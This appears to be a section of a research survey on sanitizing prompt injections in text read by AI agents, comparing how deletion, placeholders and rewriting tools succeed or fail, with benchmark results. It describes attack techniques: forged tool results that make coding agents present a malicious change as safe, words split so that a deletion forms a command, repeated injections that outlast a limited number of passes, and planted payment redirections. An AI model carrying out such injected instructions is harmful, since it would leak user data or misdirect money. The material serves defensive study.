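Asking users to approve an action protects them only if the information they see is reliable. In one of Choi and colleagues' attacks, a forged tool result led coding agents to act as if they had reviewed a harmless change to a program, when the real change was malicious. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all prompted the user for approval before accepting the change, but the reasoning they displayed was based on the forged result and made the change look safe. A developer could have found the malicious code by checking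 the change outside the agent, but the agent was supposed to save them that work.

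## What happens when the marked text is deleted

After a locator marks tokens 41 to 55 of the supplier's email, most sanitizers delete them and pass the other 45 tokens to the assistant. The assistant then reads a text that neither the supplier nor the attacker wrote, and the quality of that text depends on where the deletion starts and ends.

### Deleting, replacing, rewriting and keeping

Deletion joins the words before the span to the words after it. Datta and colleagues, for example, rejoin the sentences SONAR retains in their original order. This works well when the injection interrupts the original text. In the FIPI document where an injection splits "challenges" into "chall" and "enges", deleting all of the injected text and only the injected text would restore the word.

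SPILLWAY, the rule-based defence by Lim and colleagues, replaces the injected instruction with an inert placeholder. The placeholder prevents the text on either side from combining into something new and shows that text is missing, but it would not repair the broken word "challenges".

Rewriting suits sentences that contain both a command and a useful fact. *VIGIL* (2026) applies it to the descriptions that agents read when they choose between software tools. If a description includes a "system rule" that a malicious tool must run before any other operation, VIGIL rewrites the description as a neutral statement of what the tool does. As with PARSE, though, a false fact such as a planted account number can remain after rewriting.

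The application can also store the marked span. If it only deletes the span, the clerk may never learn that someone attacked the company. Rennervate, the locator by Zhong and colleagues, therefore reports whether it detected an injection in each document, even if the developer has switched deletion off.

### How a cut goes wrong

If a mark extends too far, deleting the marked text also removes host text. If the mark starts at token 39 instead of 41, the clerk may lose the payment date. Losing a single word can reverse the meaning. If the supplier had written "Do not pay the March invoice again" and the cut removed "not", the clerk might pay it twice.

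A mark that is too short leaves part of the injection behind. To measure the effect, Zhong and colleagues compared the backend model's answers from sanitized text with its answers from the original clean text, using AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. If sanitizing did no damage, each set of answers should win half the time. On FIPI, the answers from sanitized text won 44% to 47% of comparisons, depending on the backend.

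Results were much worse on some unfamiliar tasks. When the user asked for a grammar correction and the attacker's task was to judge whether one sentence implied another, answers from sanitized text won only 2% to 17% of comparisons. For three of the five backends, the rate was about 5% or less. Successful attacks don't explain these low rates, because only 0.7% of attacks still worked with LLaMA2, where the win rate was 5%.

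Zhong and colleagues inspected the failures and suspected that leftover injected data caused them. Injections in FIPI are short questions, while the injections in this test also contained sentences for the model to judge. When the team repeated the test with injections that had instructions but no data, the win rates for grammar correction rose by more than ten percentage points, though only to around 20%. They attribute the remaining loss to the task, since one wrongly classified token can spoil a correction that has to be exact. The Jaccard similarity between the sanitized texts and the originals was still mostly above 0.8, so much of the damage did not show up in that measure.

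Data left after deletion can do harm even without its instruction. In code tasks, for example, CommandSans removed the commands but left the malicious code. The remaining text may also still work as a command, since a capable model can often guess a deleted word such as "Forward".

Deletion can also create a command. Suppose the attacker writes "For", then an obvious decoy command, then "ward a summary of the inbox to" and an address. If the locator marks only the decoy, deleting it joins the two pieces into a working instruction. Older web filters had a similar weakness, because deleting a forbidden tag in a single pass could create a new one from the characters on either side. This attack is hypothetical, and the locator might mark the pieces too, but expert attackers did get past CommandSans by breaking up words.

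### Why some methods repeat

PromptLocate and PISanitizer (Geng et al.) both search again after a deletion in case the attacker planted several injections. PISanitizer also repeats its search because the weights in an attention head have a fixed total, so a strong injection can draw attention away from a weaker one until the strong one is deleted.

Repeated passes also help against commands that form when a cut joins the text on either side, because the next pass reads the joined text. However, every extra pass could also delete host text. If a false alarm persists, the program keeps cutting, as PromptLocate did on long documents. A fixed limit on passes can instead leave commands behind. An attacker who planted six widely spaced copies of a command could have one left after PISanitizer's fifth and final pass.

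### The cost to honest text

*Self-Study Reconsidered* measures damage by retention, the share of clean characters that remain after filtering. Retention is easy to interpret, but it gives every character equal weight, so deleting "not" from a payment instruction counts as a loss of only three characters, even though it can reverse the instruction's meaning.

Task scores measure the consequences of deletion more directly. PISanitizer, which removed only 0.81 tokens per clean document on average, left Llama-3.1-8B's scores unchanged on all six sets of long-document tasks. In the same test, with no attack present, DataFilter lowered passage-retrieval accuracy from 1.0 to 0.33 and the code-completion score from 0.42 to 0.27. DataFilter rewrites the document and was designed for shorter inputs.

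Das and colleagues compared CommandSans's output on the SEP benchmark with the same texts without injections. The two versions matched exactly in 82% of cases, and the average ROUGE-L was 0.95. Output from the tagger for malicious injections matched in 95% of cases. This is odd, because 65% of attacks still worked after it ran, and a text that still contains an injection can't be identical to the clean version. The comparison may therefore have used clean inputs, in which case CommandSans altered about 18% of clean texts, though usually only slightly.

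After an attack, a sanitizer has to restore the user's task as well as stop the attacker's. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores with PISanitizer and the combined attack:

| Task | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about research papers | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Questions drawing on several documents | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
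| Summaries of news | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Passage retrieval | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Code completion | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Code completion recovered least, scoring between 0.35 and 0.40 across six attacks. Geng and colleagues suspect that PISanitizer also deleted some clean tokens and that code is more sensitive to this. The damage also depends on the backend model. With the same surrogate choosing which tokens to delete, GPT-5 recovered from 0.24 to 0.73, compared with 0.75 without an attack. Stronger models may be better at working with damaged code.

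### Edits that keep code valid

Some attacks on code use text that a sanitizer can't delete without breaking the program. For instance, an attacker can give a variable a misleading name so that a model checking the program overlooks a bug.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, address this by editing whole units of code. Their program parses the code into a syntax tree and examines comments, quoted strings, names, and blocks that have little connection to the rest of the program. It applies three tests in order and stops testing a unit once one test flags it:

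1. Fixed rules look for suspicious phrases, invisible characters and prominent but disconnected blocks.
2. A surrogate model measures the surprisal of the unit's most surprising tokens, which the program compares with clean units of the same kind.
3. The program replaces the unit with a neutral one and measures how much the surrogate's predictions change.

By default, CodeSentinel edits only the copy that goes to the model, so the developer's files don't change. A stricter mode tries to ensure that the edited code still compiles. It can delete comments, but it replaces strings with harmless ones of the same type and renames an identifier everywhere it refers to the same thing. It deletes a block only if analysis shows the program can never reach it. CodeSentinel then reparses the result and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax.

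CodeSentinel's average F1 across six families of attack was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best of three rivals. This score counts syntax units, so it isn't comparable with a token-level F1. Sanitizing the code reduced attack success on three commercial models from 18–27% to 6–8%.

Clean code still compiled after sanitization, but it may have been less useful. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt fell from 96% to 90%. On RepoBench, another code benchmark, exact matches fell from 100% to 67% because sanitization changed the wording of the code.

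Unlike PISanitizer and PromptLocate, CodeSentinel makes all its edits at once, because changing the code between passes would change the scores. It has trouble with duplicates, as do other methods that measure influence by removal. Its detection score fell from 0.82 to 0.62 when an attacker inserted several identical triggers.

### Recovering the document and tracing the attacker

Jia and colleagues tested whether an agent could finish the user's task after PromptLocate had removed an injection. The table gives task scores on AgentDojo, with the share of deleted words that were injected (precision) and the share of injected words that PromptLocate deleted (recall):

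| Tasks | No attack | Attack | Attack, after removal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Travel | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Slack | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Office | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The Slack tasks recovered least. Deleting the marked text had cut attack success there to 5%, so the leftover injected text seldom made the agent carry out the attack, but it apparently still interfered with the user's task. Deletion of the document's own words is a less likely explanation, since precision was high. The banking result is weak evidence about recovery, because the attack had barely affected the user's tasks.

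On the short texts of OpenPromptInjection, average recovery ranged from 85% of the original score for spam detection to 100% for summarization and spotting duplicate sentences. The averages cover 15 attacks, including the eight that Jia and colleagues designed against PromptLocate.

When recovery is imperfect, the application can either discard the document and leave the task unfinished, or use the sanitized text and accept some risk. If the remaining attack succeeds with probability *r* and causes harm *H*, using the text is worthwhile only if *rH* is less than the value of finishing the task. At *r* = 0.05, *H* must be less than 20 times that value. A clerk might accept that risk for a summary but not for a large payment.

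To trace attackers, PromptLocate can use existing boundaries, such as those between product reviews. In one test, Jia and colleagues split an injection across three reviews for each of 30 products from a collection of Amazon reviews. Each product also had seven clean reviews. The injection was meant to make the summary say "poor quality". The combined attack succeeded for nine products, and an attack optimized with NeuralExec succeeded for 17.

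Under the combined attack, PromptLocate wrongly flagged 1% of the 210 clean reviews and missed 2% of the 90 injected ones, or about two mistakes of each kind. Under NeuralExec, it flagged none of the clean reviews and missed 4% of the injected ones. The original DataSentinel, judging each review separately, flagged 60% of clean reviews and missed 69% of injected ones under the combined attack.

The test had far more injected reviews than a normal website would, so an investigator should check the evidence before accusing a reviewer. Once the investigator has confirmed an attack, the application can drop the whole review, which avoids leaving fragments behind.

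### Running time and access

Geng and colleagues timed several defences on the same long documents and the same type of graphics processor, an H100. The table shows the extra seconds per query compared with no defence:

| Defence | No attack | Combined attack | GCG attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| PromptArmor | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| DataFilter | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

These times include the backend's answer, whose length can vary. PISanitizer probably takes longer under attack partly because it needs at least one more pass after deleting something. In normal use, the time without an attack matters most, since most documents are clean.

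PromptLocate took an average of 5.8 seconds on short documents with an H100 and 11 seconds with a cheaper graphics card. It is much slower on long documents, but its running time grows more slowly than the text. In one comparison, it took 10 seconds for 76 words and 22 seconds for 356. The delay is easier to accept in an investigation than when PromptLocate has to finish before an assistant can answer.

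Rennervate needs access to the backend model, but PISanitizer, PromptLocate, CommandSans and CodeSentinel don't. A company can run these four before it sends a document to an outside provider, or a user can run them on a downloaded file.

### Combining removal with a check on actions

SPILLWAY also checks where an agent's actions would send data or money, because any sanitizer can miss something. This check relies on tool outputs having separate fields. An email tool, for example, returns the sender's address in one field and the message in another. SPILLWAY records the addresses and other identifiers from such fields before it removes any text.

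When the agent proposes an action, SPILLWAY compares the destination with the user's request and these records. It generally allows a destination that the user named. It also allows one from a recorded field, unless the same value appears in free text, where an attacker could have written it. The clerk's assistant could therefore reply to the supplier, whose address is in the sender field. However the injection was worded, the assistant couldn't forward the inbox summary to the attacker, whose address appears only in the message.

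The check also blocks some legitimate actions. If the clerk asks the assistant to send a report to an address in the meeting notes, that address is in free text too. Fixed rules allow some of these cases, and a local language model reviews many of the others. The model approves an action only if the user's request implies the recipient and asks for both the action and its content.

SPILLWAY keeps the removed instructions as evidence for reviewing the agent's actions. If an action's destination appears in the removed text, SPILLWAY does not send the case to the reviewing model. Without the sanitizer, that model approved a payment to an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

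Lim and colleagues tested the check and the sanitizer separately, with Qwen3-8B as the agent. The check alone stopped every attack on AgentDojo that tried to redirect an action to the attacker. Adding the sanitizer raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 18% to 29% on Slack tasks and from 24% to 34% on travel tasks. Without the sanitizer, an agent that reads an injected command may keep trying to carry it out, even when the check blocks each attempt.

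Across three agents, the full system raised average task completion from 42% to 47% under attack and lowered it from 54% to 52% without an attack. But on Slack, completion under attack fell from 47% to 42%. In another test, injected emails came from the attacker's own address. The agent completed 61% of user tasks with the check alone and 55% with the full system, so removing text may have prevented it from completing some tasks.

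One removal rule matches the standard attack's template, so other attacks are a better test. Lim and colleagues also replayed injections from PISmith, an attack program trained to get past defences. These succeeded 57% of the time without a defence and 0.6% with SPILLWAY, but PISmith had received no feedback from SPILLWAY. On ordinary tasks, the whole system added less than half a second and less than one model call per task.

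The check protects only the destination of an action. If an attacker plants a false due date, the assistant can still put it in the clerk's summary or send it to a legitimate colleague. To prevent this, the removal rules would have to recognize the false date, but they cover only a few kinds of text.
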